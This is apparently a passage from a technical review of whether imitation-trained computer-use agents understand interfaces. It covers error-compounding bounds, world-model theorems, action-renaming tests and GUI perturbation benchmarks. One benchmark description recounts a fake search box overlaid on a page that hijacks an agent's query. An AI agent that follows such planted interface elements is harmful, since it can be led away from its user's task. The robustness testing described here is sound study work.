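Suppose that the learner chooses a wrong action with probability ε on the screens an expert would reach, in a task of T steps with a penalty of at most 1 per step. The learner's expected total penalty then exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. The bound grows with T² because the first mistake can happen at any of the T steps, and it can lead to a screen the expert never visited, where the recordings don't show what to do and every remaining step may go wrong. If ε is 1%, the bound is 1 for a 10-step task and 9 for a 30-step task.

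Some tasks do produce this kind of growth. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite the example of a program that predicts a sequence, using each prediction as input for the next. When ε is 1%, their formula gives about 3.9 expected mistakes over 30 steps, compared with 0.3 if mistakes did not carry over from step to step.

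The remedy in that paper is a procedure called DAgger. An expert first performs the task, and the learner trains on the recording. The learner then attempts the task itself, and the expert supplies the right action for each screen it reached. These corrections are added to the training data, the learner trains again, and the cycle repeats. The training data then includes examples of how to recover from the mistakes the learner tends to make.

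With enough rounds of correction, the extra loss can grow in proportion to the length of the task. The limit becomes uTε, where ε is now the error rate on the screens the learner itself reaches, and u is the most loss one wrong action can add if the expert takes over afterwards. If opening the wrong menu wastes three steps, u is 3, and the limit for a 30-step task at a 1% error rate is 0.9 wasted steps. But if one mistake can ruin the rest of the task, u may be as large as T, and the limit again grows with the square of the task's length.

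Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that pure copying, without corrections, can also keep the learner's shortfall growing only linearly with the length of the task if four conditions hold. Training must minimise log loss, which penalises a model for giving a low probability to the expert's action and is commonly used for language models. The expert must always act the same way in the same situation, the policies the model can learn must include the expert's, and the model must use one policy throughout the task rather than a separate one for each step. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the shortfall did not grow with the length of the task once they had put the rewards on a common scale.

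Recordings of several people using a phone probably break the consistency condition, since one person may open a menu where another searches. Foster and colleagues found that when experts' actions vary, quadratic growth can be unavoidable in the worst case, but it need not occur if mistakes are easy to recover from.

These theorems support the modest claim for agents trained by copying. They show that an agent can reach unfamiliar screens in a familiar app by making a mistake. The app does not change in any of the theorems, so they don't directly address a move from the dial app to the keypad app.

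### What 99% reliability amounts to

Long tasks are hard even when every screen is familiar, because each step adds another chance of error. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, the steps are independent, and one error ruins the task. Its chance of finishing is 0.99<sup>30</sup>, or about 74%, for a 30-step task and about 4% for a 318-step task. To finish 318 steps nine times out of ten, it could make only about one error in 3,000 steps.

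If the same agent notices and repairs nine out of ten of its errors, its effective reliability is 99.9% per step, and its chance of finishing 318 steps rises from 4% to about 73%.

In experiments with new apps, a small drop in an agent's reliability per step can cause a large drop in task success. By the same calculation, if reliability falls from 99% to 97% per step, success on 30-step tasks falls from 74% to 40%. The agent still chooses the right action almost every time, so judging it by success rates alone can exaggerate its loss of ability.

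### Does an agent that copes with change need a causal model?

None of these results mentions understanding, but two papers from Google DeepMind address something like it by examining what an agent must have learned to do well under many conditions.

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) describes the environment with a causal model, which is a set of variables with arrows from causes to effects and probabilities for each variable's values given its direct causes. A shift is a change made to a variable from outside, such as fixing its value, or a random mixture of such changes. The agent knows which shift has happened and must make a good decision without retraining. Its regret is how far its expected payoff falls short of the best possible expected payoff.

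They proved that if an agent has zero regret under every shift of this kind, an observer can reconstruct the causal model of everything that affects the payoff from only the agent's decisions and the payoff rule. This holds for almost all decision tasks, except those where the numbers cancel out exactly. If the regret is small but not zero, the reconstruction is approximate and may omit weak causal links. They also proved a converse, that anyone who has the causal model can work out good decisions for all these shifts.

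The proof uses the point at which the agent changes its answer. Suppose the agent must say whether an alarm will ring, and scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. In one app, 80% of newly saved alarms are switched on, but the observer doesn't know this figure. The observer tells the agent that with probability q someone saved an alarm and left it alone, and that otherwise someone forced the switch off. The alarm will then ring with probability 0.8q. A competent agent says yes while this is above 0.5, so it changes its answer when q is 0.625. The observer sees the change and divides 0.5 by 0.625 to recover the 80% figure.

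Other interventions reveal the rest of the model, including the direction of the arrows. If forcing the app to save an alarm changes whether the switch is on, but forcing the switch on doesn't change whether the alarm is saved, then saving affects the switch and not the reverse.

The theorem applies only when the agent's decision doesn't change the environment that determines its payoff, so it fits predictions about an alarm better than button presses.

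### And one that copes with many goals?

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) deals with agents whose actions do change their surroundings. The environment has a finite number of states, all visible to the agent. The probability that an action leads from one state to another never changes, and the agent can get from any state to any other. In this paper, a world model is an estimate of those probabilities.

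Each goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance, where δ is the agent's failure rate.

This proof also relies on finding where the agent's choice switches. Suppose a sync button works 70% of the time, and an observer wants to estimate that rate. The observer offers the agent two goals for its next ten presses: make the button work at most k times, or make it work more than k times. The agent's first action commits it to one of them. If k is 2, a competent agent picks "more than 2". As the observer raises k, the agent switches to "at most k" when k reaches 7, so the observer estimates a probability of about 0.7. An imperfect agent may switch slightly too early or too late, which makes the estimate less exact.

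If p is the true probability, Richens and colleagues show that the error in the estimate is at most

√[ 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For an event with probability 0.5 and an agent with a failure rate of 10%, the limit on the model's error is about 0.11 if the agent can handle goals of 50 subgoals, and about 0.03 if it can handle 500. Agents that manage longer tasks must therefore have learned more accurate models. But for an event that happens 1% of the time, the limit for 50 subgoals is about 0.02, twice the true probability, so the agent may not have learned that the event can happen at all.

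Many buttons always do the same thing. For these buttons, p is 0 or 1, and the limit is zero for any failure rate below 100%. An agent with even a modest chance of achieving each of these goals must therefore have encoded exactly what such a button does.

The result doesn't hold for goals that the agent must reach with its next action. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be perfect at these even if nothing about the probabilities can be inferred from its choices. It only has to pick the action most likely to work, and doesn't need to know whether that action works 90% of the time or 20%. An agent that learns to make single clicks correctly may therefore lack knowledge it would need for a longer task.

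### Turning the theorems around

Both papers prove statements of the form "if an agent does well under all these conditions, it has an accurate model". Equivalently, an agent that lacks an accurate model does badly under at least one of the conditions. This is the formal basis for the argument that agents without understanding can't go far beyond what they know. The theorems need no assumptions about how developers built or trained the agent.

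The theorem is also weaker than the argument. It implies that the agent must fail somewhere, but not where. An agent with no idea what "24-hour form" means might work in thousands of new apps and fail in the keypad app. An agent that works in only 60% of new apps was never broadly competent in the required sense, so the theorems imply little about what it knows. The requirement may be stricter than necessary, though. In a simulation with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered fairly accurate models from agents that did well on average but failed some goals completely.

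Training data don't appear in the contrapositive either. An agent could get its model from recorded sessions, a help page or its own experiments. To reach a conclusion about training data, we have to add the premise that the data don't contain enough information to learn the model. Richens and Everitt point out that this is often true. Data that show only how often two things occur together usually can't settle which one causes the other. If every recorded alarm was both saved and switched on, more recordings of the same kind won't show whether saving an alarm switches it on or whether the app does the two things separately. An agent that learns only from those recordings is not guaranteed to cope with an app that separates them. This is the modest claim about the weights, and it now has a proof. An agent that can flip the switch and see what happens isn't limited to such data.

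The meaning of "model" also limits what the theorems show. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use "world model" for anything from video generators to learned simulators, and that even a policy can count as containing one implicitly. Richens and colleagues mean only that an observer could calculate the probabilities from the agent's choices. They state that their proof doesn't show that the agent uses a model to plan. So the theorems can't distinguish an agent that reasons about alarms from one with an enormous store of habits, as long as the habits work under all the required conditions.

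The argument also risks being circular again, because the only evidence here that an agent has a model is its success. Its knowledge still needs to be tested separately.

Some of the theorems' assumptions also don't hold on phones. An agent can't see everything that matters, such as an alarm's switch on another screen, and an update can change what a button does. Researchers have been extending the results. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) covers agents that see only part of their environment, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites an extension of Richens and Everitt's theorem to decisions that affect the environment.

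An agent needs to know more to handle changes to the app than to handle new goals within it. Richens and colleagues show that an agent can plan perfectly for every goal in a fixed environment without knowing which of two simultaneous events causes the other. It needs that knowledge once someone intervenes on one of the events. Testing an agent on a hundred different tasks in the dial app therefore doesn't test whether it has the knowledge it will need if the app changes.

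### What we can infer from watching an agent

Developers usually have a record of an agent's behaviour in familiar apps and want to know what it will do elsewhere. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate how much such a record can reveal. They make generous assumptions: the agent acts on a causal model, always chooses what that model favours, and correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the familiar environment.

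Their example is an AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. In the familiar environment, A helps 60% of patients and B helps 40%, so the AI prefers A. Observers also know each patient's blood pressure. They want to predict what the AI will choose for patients who take a second drug that fixes blood pressure at a healthy level.

Two causal models fit all the observations exactly. The first implies that A would help 80% of these patients and B would help 20%, while the second implies that A would help 40% and B would help 80%. An AI with the first model would choose A and an AI with the second would choose B, although nobody could distinguish the two AIs in the familiar environment.

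The observers can sometimes do better. In this example, they can be sure that the AI won't choose B if two fractions add up to more than 1. The first is the fraction of A's patients who had healthy blood pressure and got better. The second is the fraction of B's patients who had healthy blood pressure and did not get better. Here the fractions are 0.4 and 0.2, which add up to only 0.6. The total could be more than 1 only if more than half of the patients had healthy blood pressure to begin with. So the observers can make this prediction only when the new situation was already common in the old environment.

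Bellot and colleagues prove that if the AI knows that something about blood pressure has changed but not what, the observers cannot rule anything out, however long they have watched. Information about the new patients and knowledge of the causal structure can both help.

This does not conflict with the work of Richens and colleagues, who recover a model from an agent's choices across a wide range of goals. The observers in the medical example see only how the agent behaves in one environment.

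These limits apply to what observers can predict about an agent. An AI whose next choice nobody can predict may still choose correctly, so the result supports only the modest claim. An agent could set a thousand alarms correctly in the ordinary dial app without showing whether it follows the function of OK or only its appearance. Bellot and colleagues also prove that observing an agent in several altered environments narrows down what it might do in the next one, which is a reason to test computer-use agents in deliberately altered apps.

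## Do agents learn what controls do or what familiar controls look like?

Renaming controls without changing what they do is one way to test whether an agent relies on familiar names.

*What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of test on agents that work through text. Trajectory-SFT is supervised fine-tuning on trajectories, the training on recorded sessions described earlier. Here a strong model performs the sessions and a weaker one learns to copy them. The test examines whether the weaker model learns what the actions do or picks up an interface shortcut, a habit tied to a surface feature such as an action's name.

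### Renaming every action

The method, PIPE (Perturb Interface Protocol for Evaluation), uses simulated environments in which an agent reads a description of its situation and writes its next action as text. The agent starts with a list of the available actions, usually with an explanation of what each one does and how to write it. PIPE changes only the names of the actions. One version replaces them with synonyms, so in the simulated shop WebShop "search" becomes "find" and "click" becomes "press". The other replaces them with meaningless symbols such as "z1" and "z2". The explanations stay the same, so an agent that reads them has the information it needs in both versions.

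A small program between the agent and the environment puts the new names into everything the agent reads and translates the agent's actions back into the old names, so the environment runs as before. If the agent writes an old name, it receives an error message. Several reviewers checked that the synonyms made the actions neither easier nor harder to understand.

Gu and colleagues applied PIPE to 16 environments from two existing test collections, AgentBench and AgentGym. Besides shopping, the tasks include household chores (ALFWorld), science experiments (SciWorld), database queries and word games. Some of the agents came already fine-tuned on AgentBench sessions. The researchers fine-tuned four others on AgentGym sessions themselves, which let them compare the same model before and after. Some of the scores, which run from 0 to 100, were:

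| Agent and environment | Original names | Synonyms | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentLM-14b (fine-tuned), WebShop | 61.2 | 4.44 | 3.08 |
| GPT-4o-mini, WebShop | 48.3 | 44.3 | 38.3 |
| Gemma3-12b before fine-tuning, SciWorld | 38.65 | 35.77 | 29.71 |
| Gemma3-12b after fine-tuning, SciWorld | 84.65 | 57.12 | 50.55 |
| Qwen3-8b before fine-tuning, ALFWorld | 46 | 47 | 52 |
| Qwen3-8b after fine-tuning, ALFWorld | 51 | 36.5 | 37.5 |

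AgentLM-14b, a fine-tuned version of Meta's 2023 model LLaMA 2, lost nearly all of its score when two words changed. GPT-4o-mini, which the researchers had not fine-tuned, lost much less.

The results for Gemma3-12b are more informative because they show what the training added. Fine-tuning raised its SciWorld score by 46 points when tested with the original names, and by about 21 points when tested with either set of new names. A little under half of the improvement therefore survived the renaming. The model had learned something useful about doing science experiments, but part of what it learned only worked with the old names.

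The tradeoff was worse in ALFWorld, where fine-tuning raised Qwen3-8b's score from 46 to 51 with the original names but lowered it by about 10 points with synonyms and 15 with symbols. The larger Qwen3-14b showed the same pattern. A developer who looked only at the score with the original names would have concluded that the training had helped.

These comparisons bear on the fourth step of the argument for a limit, that models learn to follow a control's appearance rather than its function when either would fit the training data. In SciWorld, the fine-tuned models seem to have learned a mixture of the two. All four lost between 21 and 31 points on average when the names changed, while none of the seven models without fine-tuning lost more than about 7.

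### The agent that kept clicking

In one WebShop task, an agent had to find a men's dress shirt. The valid actions were "find" and "press", but it wrote "click" to choose a filter. The error message included the correct replacement, "press", but the agent's next action was "click" again. In ALFWorld, an agent likewise repeated "go to" after an error message gave "navigate to" as the replacement.

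Ordano, whose coding agent kept typing an outdated Headscale command, suggested that error messages should name the new command. The error messages here did name it, but that made no difference, even though Claude Code had recovered with much less help.

Such cases were common in some environments. In SciWorld, the fine-tuned Gemma3-4b wrote an old name about 13 times per task after the switch to synonyms. Before fine-tuning, it did so about once every seven tasks.

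Persistent clicking is weaker evidence about understanding than it first appears. The agent in the shirt task wrote that it should select the corresponding filters, then tried to select one. It seems to have known what clicking was for, but it could not call the action anything else. Similarly, someone who moves to a country where people drive on the other side of the road may keep reaching for the gear stick with the wrong hand, even though they know what it does. The failure still matters because the agent never gets the shirt. But PIPE can't distinguish an agent that fails because it doesn't know what the action does from one that fails out of strong habit.

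Some of the falls also had little to do with the old action names. In a database task, an agent had to say how many medals the United States had won. It used the new action name "Reply" correctly, but it answered "Total", a column heading, without querying the database. It then made up several more questions and answered those too. The unfamiliar wording may have disrupted the agent's behaviour more generally.

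GPT-5-mini's score also fell in the AgentGym version of WebShop, from 21.9 to about 7 with either set of new names, although it almost never wrote the old ones. In the AgentBench version, its score fell only slightly with synonyms (36.2 to 34.2) but dropped to 1.25 with symbols. The researchers had not fine-tuned it on recorded sessions, though nobody outside OpenAI knows everything in its training data. A fall after renaming is therefore a reason to suspect an interface shortcut, but confirming it requires checking the agent's actions.

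Fine-tuning can also damage a model in ways unrelated to action names. Qwen3-14b solved every problem in a text-based maze before fine-tuning and 32% afterwards, with the original action names in both tests. If fine-tuning made the model worse at following written instructions in general, it would also have made the model worse at using a new list of actions.

### Measuring the preference for old names

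A second test offers both names at once. The agent can write "click" or "press", and both do the same thing, so an agent without a habit has no reason to favour either. Gu and colleagues summarise its choices in a number they call Interface Reliance:

IR = exp[ (1/K) × Σ log( (n<sub>old</sub> + α) / (n<sub>new</sub> + α) ) ]

The sum runs over all K tasks. For each task, n<sub>old</sub> and n<sub>new</sub> count how often the agent used the old and new names. The constant α, set to 1 in the main results, prevents division by zero when either count is zero.

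Suppose an agent uses old names 14 times and new names 0 times in its first task, and each 5 times in its second. After adding 1 to each count, the ratio of old to new names is (14 + 1) / (0 + 1) = 15 for the first task and (5 + 1) / (5 + 1) = 1 for the second. Averaging the logarithms of these ratios and exponentiating the result gives the geometric mean, √(15 × 1), or about 3.9. The ordinary average would be 8. We use the geometric mean to limit the influence of a few long tasks, which could dominate an ordinary average because an agent that has started with one name tends to stick with it for the rest of a task.

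The researchers ran each test twice, listing the old names first in one run and the new names first in the other, in case agents favour whatever comes first. They then combined the two runs.

An IR of 1 means no preference. In SciWorld, the four fine-tuned models scored between 2.65 and 7.69, and those without fine-tuning scored between 0.22 and 1.08. Gemma3-12b scored 0.22 before fine-tuning, which means it preferred the new names by more than four to one. After fine-tuning, it preferred the old names by about the same margin.

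The highest figure, 15.5, came from an AgentLM model in the AgentBench version of ALFWorld. The only words renamed there were the labels "THOUGHT" and "ACTION", which the agent writes before its reasoning and its move. The result therefore shows a strong habit of using a particular format, but it is almost no evidence of how attached the agent is to familiar actions or what it knows about lamps and drawers.

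Preferring the old names also doesn't show that an agent can't understand the new ones. A person who understands both "click" and "press" might always write "click". IR can also fail to predict how an agent will perform when synonyms replace the old names. AgentLM-70b had an IR of 0.93 on WebShop, which indicates no preference for the old names, yet its WebShop score dropped from 50.2 to 2.33 after the replacement. This may be because the formula also gives a ratio of 1 when an agent uses neither name. Or having the old names on the list may have helped the agent even when it didn't choose them.

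### Where the shortcut did not appear

Training an agent to copy recorded sessions does not always teach it the shortcut. In the AgentGym version of WebShop, fine-tuning raised Qwen3-8b's score from 10.76 to 86.41, and the fine-tuned model still scored 80.43 with synonyms and 84.71 with symbols. AgentLM's collapse in the other version of WebShop must be partly due to its older base model, its training data or the details of the test.

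Renaming also had little effect in SQLGym, where agents write database queries, and only a modest effect in TextCraft, a crafting game. Gu and colleagues suggest that agents learn what actions do when they have few actions to learn and plenty of examples of each. They propose splitting complicated training sessions into simpler ones that concentrate on single actions. TextCraft has three action names, whereas ALFWorld has 13 and SciWorld has 26. The explanation fits several of the environments, but not AgentLM's results in WebShop, which has only two actions.

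More training sometimes helped. The researchers trained Qwen3-8b for eight passes over the same sessions and tested it after each pass. On the database tasks, its score with the original names rose at first while its scores with new names fell, and its IR went up. With further training, the scores with new names recovered and the gap narrowed. The recovery was weaker on the Linux terminal tasks, and in SciWorld the gap lasted through all eight passes. A developer who stopped training as soon as the score with the original names looked good might therefore release the version most dependent on those names.

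Several of the experiment's environments have only 20 or 25 tasks, so a single task can change a score by 4 or 5 points. Most of the models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and none had to look at a screen. The results are good evidence that training on recorded sessions can create interface shortcuts, but they are a poor basis for estimating how strong those shortcuts are in current computer-use agents.

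### Screens that look different but work the same

On a real screen, an agent has to find the control as well as choose it. A page at 70% zoom or in a different font still has the same buttons with the same functions. *GUI-Perturbed* (Wang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 390 single steps from saved web pages, using four versions of each page: the original, one at 70% zoom, one with smaller text, and one with a random visual style and some elements reordered.

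All three models have 7 billion parameters and come from the same base model. Qwen2.5-VL is the general model. UI-TARS-1.5 adds training on a large collection of interface material, and GTA1 adds reinforcement learning that rewards accurate clicks. The percentages below show how often each model clicked inside the target.

| Model | Instruction names the target | Same, at 70% zoom | Instruction gives the target's position |
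|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 86.9 | 83.6 | 45.0 |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 91.0 | 84.9 | 35.0 |
| GTA1 | 92.8 | 89.2 | 65.8 |

Smaller text made no statistically significant difference in any of 12 comparisons. The new styles made a significant difference in only one, while zooming out did in nine, lowering the models' scores by 3 to 8 points. If these models had learned only the exact look of familiar pages, new colours and rearranged buttons should have lowered their scores much more.

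Their individual answers changed more than their average scores did. When the style changed, 14.9% of the outcomes changed too. The total barely moved because 378 right answers became wrong and 320 wrong ones became right. An agent can therefore stop working on a website someone needs even when its average score stays about the same.

Wang and colleagues conclude from the zoom results that the models remember where things usually are. They saw some clicks land where the target would have been at normal size. But zooming out also makes targets harder to hit. At 70% zoom, a button covers 49% of its former area, so a click the same number of pixels off-centre is more likely to miss it. Both effects probably contribute to the fall, and the experiment doesn't separate them.

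They also tried to fix the problem by fine-tuning UI-TARS-1.5 on up to 25,000 examples, most of them altered pages. No mixture improved the model's average performance, and the larger set made it worse. The method adjusted only 0.042% of the model's parameters, so the results are weak evidence of what a full training run could do.

### Disturbances in current agents

*RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested leading commercial models, which *GUI-Perturbed* did not. It gave seven agents 207 web and phone tasks, each in a clean version and a disturbed one, with 42 kinds of disturbance across the tasks. The agents that allowed a choice of model used OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and Anthropic's own agent used Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had three attempts of up to ten steps and needed to succeed only once.

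All seven agents did worse on the disturbed versions. The best of them, Self-Operating Computer, went from 85.6% of tasks to 71.4%, a relative fall of 16.6%. The relative falls ranged from 13.8% to 78.6%. AppAgent, a phone agent, had the largest, but that figure is less precise than it looks because there were only 35 phone tasks. AppAgent completed 14 of them in the clean version and 3 in the disturbed one.

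The disturbances fall into four groups, and appearance did the least damage:

| Kind of disturbance | Example | Relative fall in success |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | Smaller or low-contrast text, a cookie banner | 16.0% |
| Behavioural | A control responds in an unexpected way | 23.1% |
| Logical | Misleading or contradictory content | 26.7% |
| Temporal | An incoming call interrupts the app | 35.3% |

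Even the visual group mixes changes of appearance that leave the task as it was, such as a new font, with obstacles, such as a cookie banner that has to be dismissed or an invisible frame that can intercept the agent's clicks. Blurring and greying the page caused almost no loss, and neither did washing it out, but placing one web page inside another caused a loss of 100%. Each of the 42 disturbances appeared in about five of the 207 tasks on average, so these figures are rough. They still suggest that current models handle changes of appearance fairly well when nothing obstructs the task.

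The software around the model mattered a great deal. Under visual disturbance, the four web agents running on GPT-5.5 had relative performance falls of 6.2%, 10.1%, 20.0% and 41.4%. Since they all used the same model, its knowledge of what controls do can't explain the differences. OpenManus, which had the smallest fall, worked from text returned by its tools instead of the screen, so a strange font was unlikely to affect it. Browser-Use, which had the largest, received both a screenshot and the page's underlying structure, and picked its targets from a numbered list of elements.

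The disturbances most relevant to understanding are those that make a control's appearance misleading. In one task, a fake search box appeared over a search engine's results page. The agent typed its query there, pressed Enter and then clicked the search icon, which took it to a page that read "You are hijacked!". It went back but never found the answer. In the clean version of the task, the same agent opened the real results and read the answer from them.

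As in the altered dial app, the familiar cue misled the agent. Such cues can mislead people too, although in a pilot study people completed a sample of the disturbed tasks within ten steps.

### Tasks that become harder

A drop in success is evidence that agents rely on interface shortcuts only if the task is otherwise the same. Several of the most striking numbers come from comparisons in which the task also differs.

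The last column of the *GUI-Perturbed* results is one of these. Instead of being told to click "Submit", the model might be told to click the button above "Email". Accuracy fell by 27 to 56 points. But this instruction takes more work than matching a name, because the model has to find "Email", look in the right direction and pick out the nearest button. The result shows that these models are bad at spatial instructions, not that they fail when a familiar task looks different.

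UI-TARS-1.5 did better than the general-purpose model it descends from when the instruction named the target (91.0% against 86.9%), but worse when the instruction gave a position (35.0% against 45.0%). Training on interfaces had improved its ability to find named targets, which most instructions require, and apparently weakened its ability to find targets by position. Similarly, fine-tuning in ALFWorld helped only with the familiar names. GTA1, which was trained with rewards for clicking in the right place, did best on both kinds of instruction. UI-TARS-1.5 also improved when it wrote out its reasoning first, so it had at least some of the missing ability but wasn't using it when it answered directly.

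*GUI-Robust* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports an even steeper decline. Its recordings of ordinary computer use include 200 tasks with one of seven common problems, such as a login page, an advertisement, a lost connection or a click that does nothing. UI-TARS-1.5 completed 21.61% of the normal tasks and 4.73% of the tasks with problems. Another specialised model, CogAgent, fell from 14.38% to 2.14%.

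The problems may not account for the whole gap, because the two sets contained different tasks. The tasks with problems also required extra actions, such as waiting or asking a person for help. And the agents worked through recorded screenshots and succeeded only if they matched the recorded action and position at every step. An agent that dealt with an advertisement sensibly, but differently from the original user, would have failed.

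UI-TARS-1.5 found the right place on the screen almost as often in the tasks with problems (61.77% of steps) as in the normal ones (62.33%), but its accuracy in choosing an action fell from 35.36% to 28.88%. When a login page interrupted a task on a Chinese classified-advertising site, the model chose to click on the site's name again, which would have led back to the login page. It failed to choose what the situation required. Part of this failure is not detecting what an action did, which depends on a separate ability.

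### The same app on ten phones

An app can also look different when somebody else uses it. Two people's music apps have the same buttons but different songs. In October 2026, Park, Shim and Gong studied this in *Can Agents Work for Everyone?* with ten imaginary users. They filled ten simulated phone apps with posts, songs, chats and videos to suit each user's interests, but kept the apps' structure and rules the same. Six open models with 7 to 30 billion parameters then attempted 120 tasks for each user.

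On average, the models completed half the tasks. Their success rate ranged from 43.8% to 53.1% depending on the user. Even the most consistent model succeeded for all ten users on only about a quarter of the tasks.

Some of that variation comes from the tasks. In half of them, the target was personal, such as a post that only one user would see, so the models were looking for different things on different phones. In the other half, the instruction and target were the same for everyone, and the gap between the best and worst users was 6.9 points. Each user's success rate comes from 360 attempts. If every attempt were equally likely to succeed, chance alone would produce a gap of about 8 points between the best and worst of ten users. Real attempts vary less than that, because some tasks nearly always succeed and others nearly always fail. Still, a gap of 6.9 points is weak evidence that other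 people's content confuses the models.

Park and colleagues divided each task into stages, such as opening the list of liked videos and then choosing the right one. Models completed stages about 12 points less often when the screen held content specific to the user. These stages were probably harder for everyone, because they usually meant choosing one item from a long list of similar ones, while many of the other stages only needed a standard navigation button.

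In most of the mistakes, the model chose the wrong item. Although both instructions gave the exact title, one model opened a post with a similar title instead of scrolling down to the one it needed, and another chose the wrong video while the right one was already on the screen. Neither mistake suggests that the model didn't know what tapping on a post or a video does.

Training on recorded sessions again helped most with what stays the same. After the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on successful sessions from eight other users, its stage completion rate rose by 17.7 points on screens common to all users but by only about 4 points on screens with personal content. Its overall success rate rose from 47.5% to 55.1%, but the number of tasks it could do for all ten users fell from 27 to 24 out of 120.

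They then added reinforcement learning that compared attempts on pairs of users' phones and rewarded the model for completing the stages with personal content. Overall success rose to 64.5%, and the model completed 33 of the 120 tasks for all ten test users. None of these users took part in the training, but the researchers chose training tasks that earlier models had completed for some of them and not others. The improvement may be smaller on tasks chosen without using those results.

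## Can agents predict and recognise the effects of their actions?

Success rates are an indirect measure of whether an agent understands an interface, because an agent can tap the wrong post while knowing what tapping a post does, or finish a task while knowing very little about the controls it used. A more direct test is to ask the agent what a control will change, or to show it a change and ask what caused it.

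If an agent knows that the tick in the keypad app saves an alarm without switching it on, it can predict that result before pressing the tick. It can also notice when something else happens, such as the list staying empty because the tap missed. An agent that has learned only to press a tick at the end of a form has no expected result to compare with the new screen, so it may treat a failed tap like a successful one.

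### Reading a change

*Desktop-Delta Bench* (Pillai, Nayak and Chen, 2026) tested whether models recognise changes, separately from an agent's other tasks. People did office tasks on Linux computers while a program recorded the screen, mouse and keyboard. The researchers turned the recordings into 2,013 questions and asked them of eight models, four commercial (including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8) and four open.

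In 1,550 of the questions, the model sees the screen before and after one action and has to work out what the action was. The best models recognised clicks well, with an F1 score of 0.96. (F1 combines the share of clicks a model finds with the share of its "click" answers that are right, and a perfect score is 1.) But 71% of the actions were clicks, so a model that always answered "click" would score 0.83 on clicks. The best scores were 0.95 for typing, about 0.75 for dragging and 0.66 for keyboard commands. Keyboard commands may be hard to recognise because they can change the screen so little. Saving a file, for instance, may change one character in the window's title bar.

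The other 463 questions show three shuffled screenshots, and the model has to put them in chronological order. In 105 of these, one screenshot is a decoy from a different recording, and the model isn't told whether there is one. The best score was 65.1% on the questions without a decoy and 65.7% on those with one, both from Gemini 3.6 Flash. Random guessing would get 8.3%.

Claude Opus 4.8 spotted the decoy 97.1% of the time but got the whole answer right only 51.4% of the time. When it spotted the decoy, it ordered the other two screenshots correctly in about 53% of cases, close to the 50% expected by chance. It could tell which screenshots belonged to the same task but not which came first. Two of the open models repeated the order in which they had received the screenshots in 38% to 46% of their wrong answers.

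### Does this mean 1% reliability over ten steps?

In *Computer-Use Agents Can't Tell What Just Happened on Screen*, Nakamura treats 65% as the chance that an agent correctly reads any one step. The chance of reading ten steps in a row correctly is then 0.65^10, or 1.3%, so Nakamura concludes that an agent will misread at least one change in 98.7% of ten-step tasks.

The multiplication is right, but 65% can't be used as a rate per step because it comes from puzzles about ordering screenshots taken seconds or minutes apart, with many unseen actions in between. These puzzles make up only 358 of the 2,013 questions. A working agent has a record of the order of its screenshots and what it did between them. The scoring is also strict, since one misplaced screenshot makes the whole answer wrong. When Pillai and colleagues scored pairs of screenshots instead, the best model put 78.8% in the right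 order.

The agents' results on whole tasks don't fit the calculation either. Gemini 3.6 Flash, which scored 65.1% on the puzzles, has a reported success rate of 83% on OSWorld, a widely used set of desktop tasks. If a task took ten steps and any error ruined it, an agent would need to get about 98% of steps right to reach 83%. Nakamura accepts that agents succeed far more often than 1.3% of the time, but attributes this to luck, arguing that the agent misreads the screen, does something redundant and gets the right outcome by accident. That must happen sometimes, and Pillai and colleagues also warn that a completed task doesn't prove the agent understood every screen. But when an agent succeeds by looking at the screen again and correcting its mistake, that isn't just luck.

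Some developers have built agents that check the effects of their actions. *Surfer 2* (2025) describes how Agent S3, a desktop agent, makes several attempts at a task in parallel. It summarises the actions and effects of each attempt, and a judge model compares the summaries to choose the best attempt. Because the judge relies on these summaries, an agent that misreads what its actions did would mislead the judge too.

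### Predicting a change

An agent can recognise a change only after acting, so to avoid a mistake it can't undo, it has to predict the change first. In *MobileWorldBench*, Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues (2025) gave models phone screens and actions, and asked 1,787 yes-or-no questions about the next screen. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 79.1% correct. The other models scored between 61% and 77%, and guessing would score about 50%. People scored 84.4%, and they can't reach 100% because the current screen doesn't always give enough information about the next one.

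Developers can also give an agent a separate predictor, called a world model, which uses the current screen to predict what a proposed action will change. Suppose an agent has just saved an alarm in the keypad app and is deciding whether to report success or flip the switch. The world model predicts that reporting success would leave the alarm off and that flipping the switch would turn it on. A scoring model compares both predictions with the user's request, and the agent takes the action with the higher score.

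The prediction can be text ("the alarm's switch will turn on"), an image of the next screen, code that a browser can draw as a screen, or a hidden state, which is a list of numbers inside the model that summarises the next screen. Li and colleagues use text because a model that predicts an image has to make up many irrelevant details, such as the headlines that appear when a user scrolls through a news app.

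In *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents*, Yu, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that predictors drawing the whole screen often return something close to the current screen, even when the real screen changes a great deal. They call this the identity shortcut, and they saw more of it when the real changes were larger.

Their own model predicts a hidden state that summarises the next screen. Training moves each prediction closer to the summary of the real next screen and further from the summaries of the current screen and other screens, so the model can't do well by copying the current screen. The same network also learns to choose the right action from a list of candidates. In use, the developers discard the part that predicts and keep only the part that scores candidates, on the theory that learning to predict has improved the network's choices.

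Both groups tested their methods on AndroidWorld, a set of tasks in real Android apps, and added the parts one at a time. The figures are the percentages of tasks completed:

| Version of the agent | Li and colleagues | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 46.9 | 27.7 |
| With scoring of candidate actions | 49.1 | 36.4 |
| With scoring and prediction | 50.8 | 38.2 |
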